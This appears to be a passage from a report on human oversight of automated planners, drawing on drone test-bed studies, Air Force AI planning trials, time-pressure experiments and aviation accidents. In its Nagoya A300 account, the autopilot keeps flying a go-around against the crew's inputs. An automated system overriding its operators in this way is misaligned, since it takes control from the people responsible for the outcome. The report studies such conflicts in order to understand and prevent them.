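The planner in the OPS-USERS test bed had a different limitation: it could not look far ahead. Cummings and colleagues compared the results of people who guided it with those of a single operator who accepted every plan it proposed. Guidance improved some results by up to 50%, but only on part of the mission.

In the experiment, 31 participants each supervised the vehicles in three 10-minute missions. The system prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. The comparison covers only the nine participants who consistently responded to the prompts as instructed. They changed about 30% of the plans the system proposed. The obedient operator completed 27 missions without changing a plan or adding a search task.

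| Measure | Effect of human guidance |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | At least 20% better at every interval, and up to 50% better |
| Tracking of known targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

Operators helped with searching because the planner calculated each vehicle's search path only four waypoints ahead. Computation grows exponentially with path length, so a longer horizon would have made planning too slow. Operators could look at the whole map and create a search task in a distant area that no vehicle had visited. They shared the planner's goal of finding targets, so most of this gain probably came from looking further ahead rather than from correcting the planner's goal.

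Operators had less to add on the other tasks. The planner kept track of known targets 79% to 99% of the time without help, and operators could influence tracking only indirectly. Strikes followed a fixed procedure in which the armed aircraft shadowed a hostile target until ordered to destroy it, and the planner could position the aircraft for this by itself.

At the 120-second interval, guided vehicles covered about as much ground as unguided ones but found at least 20% more targets. Measuring only the area searched would have missed this benefit. Cummings and colleagues attributed it to people's ability to judge when to search an area again and when to abandon a poor plan.

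The timing of the prompts also changed what the system did. Without guidance, the vehicles searched more ground as the interval between plans grew. They searched when they had no other task, and new tracking and strike tasks had to wait for the next plan, so a longer interval probably left more time for searching. Lengthening the interval therefore worked like giving search more weight in the objective function, although the interval was not part of that function. Designers who change how often a planner proposes new plans may unintentionally change the mission's priorities.

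The 50% figure probably overstates what an average operator would add, because the nine cooperative operators in the comparison performed significantly better than the other 22 participants. The comparison also favors human guidance, because the designers intended the operator to contribute search tasks and the obedient operator contributed none. A planner built to work alone might have had a better way to cover distant areas.

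### Reviewing plans in a simulated disaster

The simulations above used vehicles, but people often object to changing partners halfway through a task. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues studied a planner that assigned tasks to people in an outdoor game (*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*). Players with phones carried virtual targets to safety across a university campus before a radioactive cloud reached them. Each target required two players with specific roles. Fuel, for example, required a soldier and a transporter. The planner chose the pairs and their targets to rescue as many targets as possible with little travel.

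In one version of the game, the planner sent its assignments straight to the players, and coordinators at headquarters could intervene only by text message. In a later version, the coordinators decided when to request a plan and could edit it before approving it. Fischer and colleagues ran two games with each version.

| | Planner instructed players directly | Headquarters reviewed the plan first |
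|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Assignments accepted | 24 | 30 |
| Assignments completed | 21 | 28 |
| Share of all targets rescued | 71.8% | 70% |

The completion rate was about 42% in the first version and 72% in the second, but the share of targets rescued hardly changed. This is partly because the two rates count different things. In the second version, the planner produced 45 assignments and the coordinators created five, but players saw only the 39 that the coordinators approved. Players completed 28 assignments, which is 72% of those approved but 56% of all 50. In the first version, players also completed some tasks they had never formally accepted. The coordinators' review seems to have spared players many instructions they would not have followed, without leading to more rescues. Fischer and colleagues also warn that the interface and the participants differed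 between the versions, so the improvement may not come from the review alone.

In the first version, players were much more willing to follow some instructions than others. After finishing a task, they followed 21 of the 23 instructions that let them stay with their current partner and half of those that required new teams. They followed only 22% of instructions that interrupted a task already under way, and one of the 17 instructions to join a player who was far away.

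The planner's goals and its world model both contributed to this. The objective function gave no value to keeping a team together or letting it finish its task, and players cared about both. The planner also underestimated how long it would take to form a new team. One player told to join a distant partner took about two minutes to find him, and by then the planner had given him another task. With more accurate estimates of such delays, the planner would have changed teams less often, but players might still have objected to leaving a partner halfway through a rescue.

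Coordinators could correct some of these problems when they reviewed plans. In one game, the planner was about to reassign two players who were already heading for a target, because they had not both pressed the button to accept the task. The coordinator, who had better information, saw the mistake, marked the existing assignment to be kept and asked for another plan.

In another case, the coordinator made the plan worse. He called the planner's opening assignments stupid and replaced three of the four targets with ones close to the cloud, explaining that the far ones should come first. Two players "died" trying to reach a target, and players completed only one of the three new assignments. The planner had a model of how the cloud would spread. Its goal was the same as the coordinator's, to save as many targets as possible, so he seems to have misjudged the danger.

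### The US Air Force trials

In 2025 the US Air Force began comparing AI planning tools with military staff in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). At short events, software teams build tools that the officers and enlisted personnel who direct air operations try in simulated missions. The first event, in April 2025, dealt with an early step in planning. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, the tools had to determine which actions towards a target or other entity were possible, permissible and desirable. The Air Force reported that the tools sped up this work sevenfold, with no more mistakes than people made.

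In the DASH-2 experiment of July 2025, staff and automated tools chose weapons and aircraft to strike a set of targets. Staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the tools' plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. He said the developers had only two weeks, too little time to include every relevant factor and check the results.

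The sensor error was a failure of the tool's world model. A sensor that cannot see through cloud is useless on a cloudy day whatever the commander's priorities, so changing the weights would not have helped. The goals would have been misaligned if the tool had accounted for the weather and still chosen a plan with too high a risk of missing the target, but Claude did not describe an error of that kind.

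The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. It adds that in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is compatible with Claude's account, since staff also make mistakes. But the tools' speed makes their mistakes harder to manage. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, the operator would face about 90 invalid options for each problem, and finding subtle errors among them would take expertise and time.

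DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with harder problems, including how to protect a disabled Navy ship and how to investigate an unusual electromagnetic signal. Six company teams and one Air Force team built the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

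In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained that the conditions favoured the best tool in several ways. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them problems that also involved sea, space and electronic warfare. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had unclassified substitutes for the classified networks and data they normally use. They received about 20 pages of documents in advance, and many forgot or misremembered what they had read. They had an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers purposely put them under pressure.

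The tools received the same documents, but the best tool's developers had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The 97% is the best tool's result only, and it reflects this human preparation as well as the algorithm. The comparison provides little evidence of how experienced staff would do on familiar problems. But in real operations, staff also face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and a tool that retains every detail of its briefing would be useful to them.

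DASH-3 also did not show whether the tools could handle weather, the factor in Claude's example of an error from DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. A tool could have reached 97% without being able to match sensors to the weather.

A valid plan can still be misaligned with the commander's goals. It may be feasible and tactically sound but serve a priority the commander has dropped. The published results do not show how often the tools' top choice matched what the operators or commander would have preferred. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a good starting point. She did not say whether those outputs needed better facts or different priorities.

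In a May 2026 trial called MASH, the Air Force combined several tools, each of which could come from a different company. One identified what was happening, another matched it with available forces, and a third generated courses of action. An officer said his team had previously needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The analysis was still under way, and the Air Force did not report how many of the plans were valid.

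Combining tools creates more opportunities for error. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. A mistaken priority could also spread from one tool to the next. If the first tool classified a drifting ship as unimportant, the others might never evaluate a plan to protect it, even if their own weights matched the operator's.

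Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later 2026 trial whose scenarios included mid-mission changes to the rules of engagement. Operators also had to weigh competing aims in problems with no perfect answer. Such a trial could show how much plan quality suffers when a tool keeps pursuing the old priorities, but Henley gives no results for plan quality before or after the rules changed.

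## Why operators accept, correct or fight a misaligned plan

A plan that pursues the wrong goal does little harm if the operator notices in time and changes it. But noticing takes time, and the planner largely determines how much of it there is. If a new plan arrives every 30 seconds and a review takes 20, the operator is busy two-thirds of the time before doing anything else. More generally,

busy share = review time ÷ time between plans + share of time spent on other work

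In one set of ten-minute missions on the OPS-USERS test bed, Clare found that other tasks (identifying targets, approving strikes and handling messages) took up about 45% of operators' time. He also cites several studies in which performance began to fall once people were busy for more than about 70% of a mission. The table combines these figures with the 20-second review.

| Time between plans | Time spent on reviews | Total with other work | Longest review that keeps the total at 70% |
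|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 67% | 112% | 7.5 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 44% | 89% | 11 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 17% | 62% | 30 seconds |

An operator who gets a plan every 30 seconds would need 112% of the available time to do all the work, so they have to skim some plans, skip others or leave targets unidentified. In the missions Clare analysed, operators were busy more than 70% of the time for almost the whole mission when prompts came every 30 seconds. When prompts came every 45 seconds, they were mostly busy 70% of the time or less.

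An operator can see in seven seconds that a new plan covers more ground than the old one. Checking whether it fits an order from two minutes ago probably takes longer, because the operator has to recall the order and work out what the plan gives up.

### Following the planner's pace

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested prompting intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds on the same test bed. Rapid replanning raised operators' workload and lowered overall system performance. Performance was also worse when the operator's timing for looking at new plans differed from the planner's. Operators who ignored the prompts and called up new plans at their own rapid pace increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

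At least a third of the operators ignored the preset intervals, and about 35% found the planner frustrating. Operators with negative attitudes toward unmanned aircraft tended to perform poorly, while those who played video games tended to work with the planner more and perform better.

The operators chose whether to follow the prompts, so frantic replanning may have been a response to a mission that was already going badly rather than the cause. The planner had a fixed objective function, and the experimenters judged performance by how well operators searched for, tracked and destroyed targets, which is roughly what the planner was built to do. If an order had given operators goals that conflicted with that function, keeping to the planner's pace might have been the worse strategy.

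In a follow-up study, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 operators a dial to set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds, or to turn the prompts off. Each operator flew three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, most often when the interval started at 120 seconds, because many seemed unwilling to wait that long. They still tended to stay near the starting value. Half of those who started at 30 seconds had an average setting of 30 seconds or less.

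With the dial, workload no longer differed between the three starting intervals, but operators still found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when they started at 30 seconds. On average, they did not open new plans more often in those missions. Total workload therefore cannot explain the whole effect. Frequent alerts may hurt performance by interrupting other tasks, but the experiment did not test this separately.

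### Clare's model of trust and intervention

Clare built a simulation to explain why some operators intervene more than others. He started from the 60 20-minute missions in which orders changed every five minutes, and compared the 11 that covered the most ground with the 26 that covered the least. In the best missions, operators replanned more often, spent less time on each plan and created more search tasks, without being significantly busier. They were also less satisfied with the planner's plans.

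Clare used satisfaction as a stand-in for trust, which he defined as the attitude that the planner will help the operator reach a goal in an uncertain situation. His explanation was that the best operators had realised early that the planner searched short-sightedly, and had compensated for it. But they rated their satisfaction after each mission, so the ratings cannot show that low trust came first.

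The simulation follows one measure of performance, the share of the map that the vehicles have searched. It divides the map into 4,150 cells and calculates how many new ones the vehicles reach each second:

coverage rate = (S + H) × unsearched cells ÷ all cells

S is the vehicles' search speed without guidance, which Clare estimated at 2.9 cells per second. H is the operator's contribution, which can be negative. The rate falls during the mission because the vehicles increasingly pass over ground they have already searched.

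The simulated operator perceives this rate after a delay and compares it with an expected rate:

gap = (expected rate − perceived rate) ÷ expected rate

If an operator expects 3 cells per second and sees 2.4, the gap is 20%. The operator's expectation slowly drifts toward the observed rate.

The gap determines how capable the planner seems. Clare used an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

judged capability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(gap − g₀)))

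where g₀ is the gap at which judged capability is 50% and k sets how steep the curve is. In his version, most of the confidence disappears as the gap grows from zero to 30%.

Trust then moves toward judged capability, but with some inertia:

change in trust per second = (judged capability − trust) ÷ τ

When τ is large, the operator takes a long time to change their mind. As trust falls, the operator creates more search tasks, again along an S-shaped curve, and each search task leads to a certain number of replans.

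These interventions have two effects. More search tasks raise H, from a minimum of −1 cell per second to a maximum of 2. They also add to the operator's workload:

workload = other work + (search tasks × time per task + replans × time per replan) ÷ length of period

Up to a workload of about 70%, this makes almost no difference. Above that, the simulation multiplies H by a factor that drops steeply and reaches zero when the operator is busy all the time. H then feeds back into the coverage rate, and the cycle repeats.

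When the workload is moderate, the cycle corrects itself. Poor coverage lowers trust, so the operator creates more search tasks and coverage recovers. When Clare gave the simulated operator a lot of other work, the same response became self-defeating. The operator kept creating search tasks in response to poor results, but after about 150 seconds the extra effort added less and less. The tipping point in that run was a workload of about 80%.

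Lowered expectations can also do harm. An operator who gets used to poor coverage comes to expect it, so they trust the planner again and stop intervening, although it has not improved. When Clare fitted the simulation to the weakest group, the fitted model gave that group the lowest initial expectations and the highest initial trust.

Goals enter this model only indirectly. Clare argues that they shape what the operator expects and how capable the planner seems, but the simulated operator looks only at coverage. If a new order gives priority to tracking and the vehicles keep searching efficiently, the gap between expected and perceived performance stays at zero, trust stays high, and the simulated operator leaves the misaligned plan alone.

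One way to fix this would be to calculate the gap from the operator's own score for the plan. In the earlier example, the operator valued the planner's choice at 0.42 and the best available plan at 0.82. An operator who expects 0.82 would see a gap of 0.40 ÷ 0.82, or 49%, which is the loss as a share of the best score. But an operator who does not know the better plan exists will expect less and see a smaller gap, so a large loss need not cause any distrust.

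### Testing the model

The simulation reproduced the growth in coverage very closely. Its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.97 for the strong group, the weak group and all missions together, and its error at the end of the mission was below 3%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a curve that rises and levels off is easy to match. If H stays constant, the coverage equation alone gives

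share searched = 1 − e^(−(S + H)t ÷ 4,150)

The formula, which does not include trust, gives 57% after 20 minutes with no human contribution. Clare's single test mission with an operator who accepted everything reached 56%. For the strongest group, whose combined speed he estimated at 4.9 cells per second, the formula gives 76%, and the group reached 77%.

The fit was much poorer for how often operators intervened, which is where trust should matter most. R² was 0.01 to 0.40 for the rate of creating search tasks and at most 0.04 for replanning, compared with 0.50 to 0.70 for workload. On the ten-minute missions with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, R² for search tasks rose to 0.78 and 0.96. But a ten-minute mission has only five two-minute counts to match, and Clare had several settings to adjust.

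The curve for H is also puzzling at its low end. Operators in the weak group created about 2.4 search tasks every two minutes, and Clare estimated that they slowed the search by 0.5 cells per second compared with the planner alone. His curve implies that creating fewer tasks would slow the search even more, yet the operator who accepted everything created none and, by definition, did not slow it. The weak group may have slowed the search because of where they sent the vehicles or how long they took over each plan, neither of which the curve includes.

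None of these data sets measured trust directly, so Clare ran a new experiment in which he tried to change it. He found that people who often play computer and video games were more inclined to trust the planner too much. He primed some of these gamers with information intended to shape their attitude, which lowered their initial trust. They performed 10% better than gamers he had primed to trust the planner more, and the simulation accurately predicted the effect of priming.

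This is better evidence than the satisfaction ratings, because Clare created the difference in trust himself. But he compared two primed groups, so some of the 10% difference may have come from high-trust priming making people perform worse. The planner also had a known weakness in searching. With a better planner, low-trust priming could have led gamers to interfere with good plans.

The result seems to conflict with the 2010 study, where people with gaming experience did better because they worked with the planner more. The two results are compatible if responding to a planner is different from trusting it. An operator can open every new plan promptly and still add search tasks because the plan looks short-sighted, which is roughly what the best operators did in the 60 missions.

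### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough, can lead operators to approve a misaligned plan. Clare notes that researchers have linked excessive trust to deadly accidents in several fields. Too little trust, as with the coordinator who overruled the planner in the simulated disaster, is also a problem because every unnecessary change takes time and may make a sound plan worse.

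How much trust is right depends on how often the planner is wrong. Suppose that accepting a misaligned plan costs 0.40, that changing a sound plan costs 0.10, and that a change always repairs a misaligned plan. If a share p of the plans is misaligned, the average losses are

accepting every plan: 0.40p

changing every plan: 0.10(1 − p)

The two habits each lose 0.08 per plan at p = 0.2, so a perfect check could save at most that much there. When fewer than one plan in five is misaligned, an operator who has no time to check does better to accept them all.

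A new order can change p within seconds. If p jumps from 0.05 to 0.8, the loss from accepting everything rises from 0.02 to 0.32 per plan, while the loss from changing everything falls from 0.095 to 0.02. The operator's habits will change more slowly. For example, if an operator's trust starts at 90% and their judgment of the planner's capability falls at once to 30%, Clare's trust equation with τ = 5 minutes gives a trust of 79% after one minute and 52% after five. By then, the next order may already be arriving.

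Trust calibration means matching trust in a system to its actual performance. For a planner whose goals can go out of date, calibrating trust to its average record is not enough. An hour of good plans gives operators reason to trust its routes and timings, but little evidence that its plans fit an order that came in a minute ago.

In a search-and-rescue simulation that Clare used to test his model, teams of two operators supervised 24 robots that searched a building for victims on their own. The operators could take over one robot at a time and drive it by hand. Many complained that the robots went back to places they had already explored, and they drove the robots by hand more in later trials. Teams that rarely took over found significantly fewer victims than the others. But teams that took over most often found no more victims than the middle group, and they reported more time pressure.

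### AI advice under time pressure

Recent experiments test whether people accept more wrong AI advice when they have less time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit.

The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates (roughly 40 of 560), an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it left the estimates further from the truth. Some reversals might have happened without the AI, since an expert's estimate for a borderline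 image can shift from one day to the next, and no group repeated the task unaided to measure this.

The experts also relied on the AI more when they had less time. An earlier paper from the same research group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). An expert who moves from 20% to 30% after the AI suggests 40% scores 0.5. Average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. The experts' confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5, so they gave little sign of feeling that the time limit affected their judgment.

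Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that time pressure can lead people both to accept wrong AI advice and to reject correct advice. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

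The time limit slightly lowered accuracy. Participants who saw explanations written by a language model were significantly less likely under the time limit to use correct advice and to reject incorrect advice. A further analysis of all the kinds of pressure and explanation found a clear effect only on the rejection of incorrect advice. The adviser was wrong half the time, so participants gained nothing by generally trusting or distrusting it. The numbers would therefore not apply to a planner that is usually right.

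Earlier research is divided on whether time pressure makes people depend more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which it did and another in which people depended on automation less. What people see first may partly explain the difference. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support in emergency medicine, reviews experiments which suggest that people in a hurry stick with their starting point, whether that is the AI's recommendation or their own first judgment. In another experiment it reviews, people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the recommendation first, with similar accuracy.

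When an operator opens the comparison screen in OPS-USERS, the working copy is identical to the planner's new proposal, so any correction starts from the planner's priorities. This saves time when those priorities are right, but otherwise the operator might do better to decide what the plan should achieve before looking at it.

The pathology and hotel-review experiments varied the time available and the help people received, but kept the goal the same. The share of tumour cells in an image and whether a review is genuine do not depend on what the participant wants. A misaligned plan, however, may contain no factual error for an operator to find. The experiments support the claim that time pressure can weaken checking, but they do not measure how often people in a hurry overlook a wrong goal. Measuring this would require a trial in which the advice stays accurate and the instructions change.

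### Whether faster planners leave more time for review

Developers can reply that a faster planner gives the operator more time to check. If a decision is due in 60 seconds, cutting the planning time from 40 seconds to one gives the operator 59 seconds for review instead of 20. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, the software saved enough time for a very thorough review.

This works as long as the number of decisions stays the same. The OPS-USERS planner can offer a new plan about every ten seconds, and operators had 30 seconds or more only because the experimenters held plans back. Organisations may also prefer to use the time for more work. With the tools in the Air Force's MASH trial, one team could fit in several more taskings, leaving roughly ten minutes for each, including any review. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure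 control over AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

People do not always use the time they have, either. In Haduong and Smith's study, participants with a 30-second limit took 20 seconds on average, while those without the limit took about 30. In the experiment with the dial, operators who started with 120 seconds between prompts tended to shorten the interval. Clare and colleagues thought these operators might have been bored.

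In the 60 missions, the operators who covered the most ground spent less time on each plan than the weakest group did, perhaps because they already knew what to look for. More time per plan may therefore not be what operators need most. A wrong priority is harder to spot than a gap in the search pattern, which is visible on the map. An extra 39 seconds will help most if the screen also shows which goals the plan serves.

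## Accidents in which automation pursued a different goal

In an experiment, a misaligned plan costs the operator points. Aircraft accidents show what a conflict between people and automation can cost when lives depend on the outcome, and investigators have reconstructed several of these conflicts second by second. But a crew fighting its own aircraft does not prove that the two had different goals, because a faulty sensor can start the same fight. An accident is a clear case of goal misalignment only if three things are true:

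- The automation worked as designed, given the data it received.
- It pursued an end that the operator did not hold at that moment.
- The difference contributed to the harm.

False data can make an operator and automation appear to have conflicting goals when they share one. As in the earlier check for planners, their goals differed only if they would still have worked against each other with the correct facts. Automation that passes this test may still be badly designed, and the operator's goal may be the more dangerous of the two.

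### China Airlines flight 140

On the night of 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 with 271 people on board was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the GO lever. This lever starts a go-around, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing, adds power and climbs away, but the crew still meant to land.

The outcome depended on two surfaces at the tail, the elevator and the stabiliser. Pushing the control wheel forward moves the elevator, which lowers the nose. The elevator is attached to the stabiliser, which is about three times as large. The autopilot can tilt the whole stabiliser. If the two surfaces work against each other for long enough, the stabiliser overpowers the elevator.

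Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), reconstructed the last 100 seconds from the flight recorders:

| Seconds after the GO lever | Crew | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First officer triggers the lever by accident | Go-around mode comes on and thrust rises |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots; first officer pushes the wheel forward to get back down to the landing path | Autopilots, in go-around mode, start tilting the stabiliser nose-up |
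| 31 | First officer keeps pushing | Stabiliser is close to its nose-up limit |
| About 43 | Autopilots go off; crew continues the approach | Stabiliser stays where it is |
| 52 | Crew continues the approach | Stall protection adds thrust, which raises the nose |
| 57 | Captain takes over at about 510 feet | Nose keeps rising against his full push |
| 66 | Captain gives up the landing and calls for a go-around | Thrust rises again and the aircraft climbs steeply |
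| 86 | Captain cannot stop the climb | Aircraft stalls at about 1,730 feet |
| 100 | | Aircraft hits the ground beside the runway |

The crash, which killed 264 people, meets all three conditions. The commission ran a simulation using the recorded flight data, and the calculated stabiliser movement agreed well with the recorded movement, so the flight computers had worked as designed. The autopilots were steering the aircraft into a climb while the crew was trying to reach the runway. Neither was acting on false sensor data, and correct information would not have ended the conflict. The commission wrote that the design allowed "two control inputs for two different objectives" at once, and it listed the resulting conflict between stabiliser and elevator among 12 factors that together caused the accident.

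Part of the crew's problem was what engineers call mode confusion, which occurs when someone tries to control a highly automated system without understanding which mode it is in or what that mode is meant to achieve. The confusion at Nagoya was only partial, because the captain noticed at once that the first officer had triggered the lever. He told him to disengage it and warned him twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. But neither pilot seems to have understood how to leave the mode or what would happen if they pushed against it.

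On this aircraft, pressing the button for landing mode did not cancel a go-around, although it was the obvious choice for a crew that wanted to land. The pilots first had to select some other mode. If they selected only a new vertical mode, the words "GO AROUND" disappeared from the display while part of the function remained active, and the manual did not explain this.

Pushing against the autopilot made the situation worse. In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the wheel disconnected the autopilot, but in go-around mode and the last part of an automatic landing, it moved the elevator and left the autopilot controlling the stabiliser. The harder the first officer pushed to descend, the further the autopilot tilted the stabiliser to return the aircraft to a climb. The operator's detour in the harbour example also fails because the automation keeps its original goal, but that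 planner needs approval and can only propose its own route again, whereas the autopilot could move the stabiliser without approval.

The crew had little chance of noticing the stabiliser's movement. According to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the elevator's opposite movement masked the problem. The cockpit was dark, and the indicators were on the centre console, outside the pilots' forward view. Airbus had originally designed the aircraft to make a sound whenever the stabiliser moved. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce the sound during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it whenever the autopilot was in command.

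At 66 seconds the captain decided to go around. His goal now matched the GO lever's function, but the stabiliser was still near its nose-up limit and the extra thrust raised the nose further, to about 53 degrees according to the FAA. Agreeing on a goal again does not undo what the automation has already done. A drone fleet operator has a milder form of this problem if the planner has sent every vehicle to the wrong end of the map before anyone corrects its weights.

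The automation's goal, a go-around, was reasonable. Go-arounds are routine, and if the crew had let the aircraft climb, they could probably have circled and landed. The danger came from the crew trying to land while the automation was flying a go-around.

The strongest evidence that the conflict mattered comes from a fix that Airbus had already designed. Crews had similarly fought the autopilot in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the 1985 incident, the autopilot was holding 4,200 feet while the crew pushed the nose down to keep descending, and the nose rose to 24 degrees before they recovered. In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard during a go-around above 400 feet. It classed the change as recommended rather than mandatory. China Airlines decided to install it whenever a flight computer next needed repair, but none needed repair before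 the accident. The commission concluded that the change would have kept the aircraft out of its dangerous state. It would have worked with the same sensors and crew because it removed the competing goal once the pilot resisted it.

The commission also criticised the crew's coordination and the captain's delay in taking over. Goal misalignment may still have contributed to the accident, but these errors make it impossible to say how much.

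### A false reading on the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, fell into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019)). Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia and killed 157, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

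Boeing had added software called MCAS, which tilts the stabiliser to lower the nose when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. It operates only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up. On the Lion Air aircraft it relied on a single sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that a repair shop had most likely caused this error by calibrating the sensor wrongly.

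MCAS therefore lowered the nose of an aircraft that was in no danger of stalling. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, a limit Boeing had raised from 0.6 degrees after flight tests showed a need for more. Two full activations, with no correction in between, were enough to move the stabiliser to its extreme nose-down position. The pilots could move it back with a switch on the control wheel, but this also reset MCAS, which could then activate again.

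The captain countered each activation for a while, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer used the switch too little and instead pulled on the control column with up to 46 kilograms of force, and the aircraft kept descending.

MCAS operated as designed, and its conflict with the pilots contributed to the deaths. But the accident does not meet the condition that the automation and the crew had different goals. The pilots also wanted to avoid a stall, and the conflict arose because MCAS responded to a false sensor reading. With a correct reading, it would not have activated.

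The Lion Air accident is better classed as a sensor fault than as goal misalignment, even though MCAS was pushing the nose down while the pilots wanted it up. If every unwanted movement counted as a separate goal, any sensor fault would be goal misalignment, and the term would no longer help anyone choose a remedy. Comparing two sensors could have exposed the false reading on the Lion Air flight, but it would not have helped at Nagoya, where the readings were correct.

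The two accidents would have been hard to tell apart from the cockpit, because in both the control felt heavy and the stabiliser moved without the pilots' command. The pilots also lacked information about the cause, since Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and the training. A crew who flew the same Lion Air aircraft the day before met the same fault and survived by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. They took about 3 minutes 40 seconds to find this solution, during which MCAS activated 12 times. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds.

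Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) includes the reliance on one sensor among the nine contributing factors that KNKT listed. Boeing's design deserves blame even if none of the nine factors was a disagreement about goals, because the system could repeatedly counteract the crew's inputs based on readings from one sensor.

### Opposite orders at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, as a last resort, orders the pilots on board to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend.

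A controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic in his airspace alone, moving between two workstations. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his order, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

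Germany's accident investigators found no evidence of a TCAS malfunction. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes avoiding collisions as a common task of air traffic control and TCAS. Everyone involved shared the software's goal of keeping the aircraft apart, so this was not an accident in which automation pursued a different goal.

Two plans were workable. TCAS directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller intended the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level, which might have avoided a collision, although it was too late to keep the required distance. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both descended. Changing the weights given to different goals in either plan would not have helped, since both plans were already meant to prevent a collision.

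The crews lacked a clear rule about which order to obey. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes how the Tupolev's operations manual put the controller's instructions first and treated TCAS as an additional aid. Another passage, which the BFU quotes, prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. The copilot pointed out twice that TCAS was ordering a climb, but his colleagues trusted the controller. The controller had no display of the TCAS orders, and he did not hear the Boeing's crew report theirs by radio 13 seconds before the collision.

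The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous, and that TCAS automatically send controllers the orders it gives pilots. Chin and colleagues would probably call the conflict between TCAS and the controller horizontal misalignment, but the recommendations address it with a rule of precedence and shared knowledge of the plan, rather than by getting a planner to adopt the operator's priorities.

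### The Patriot shootdowns

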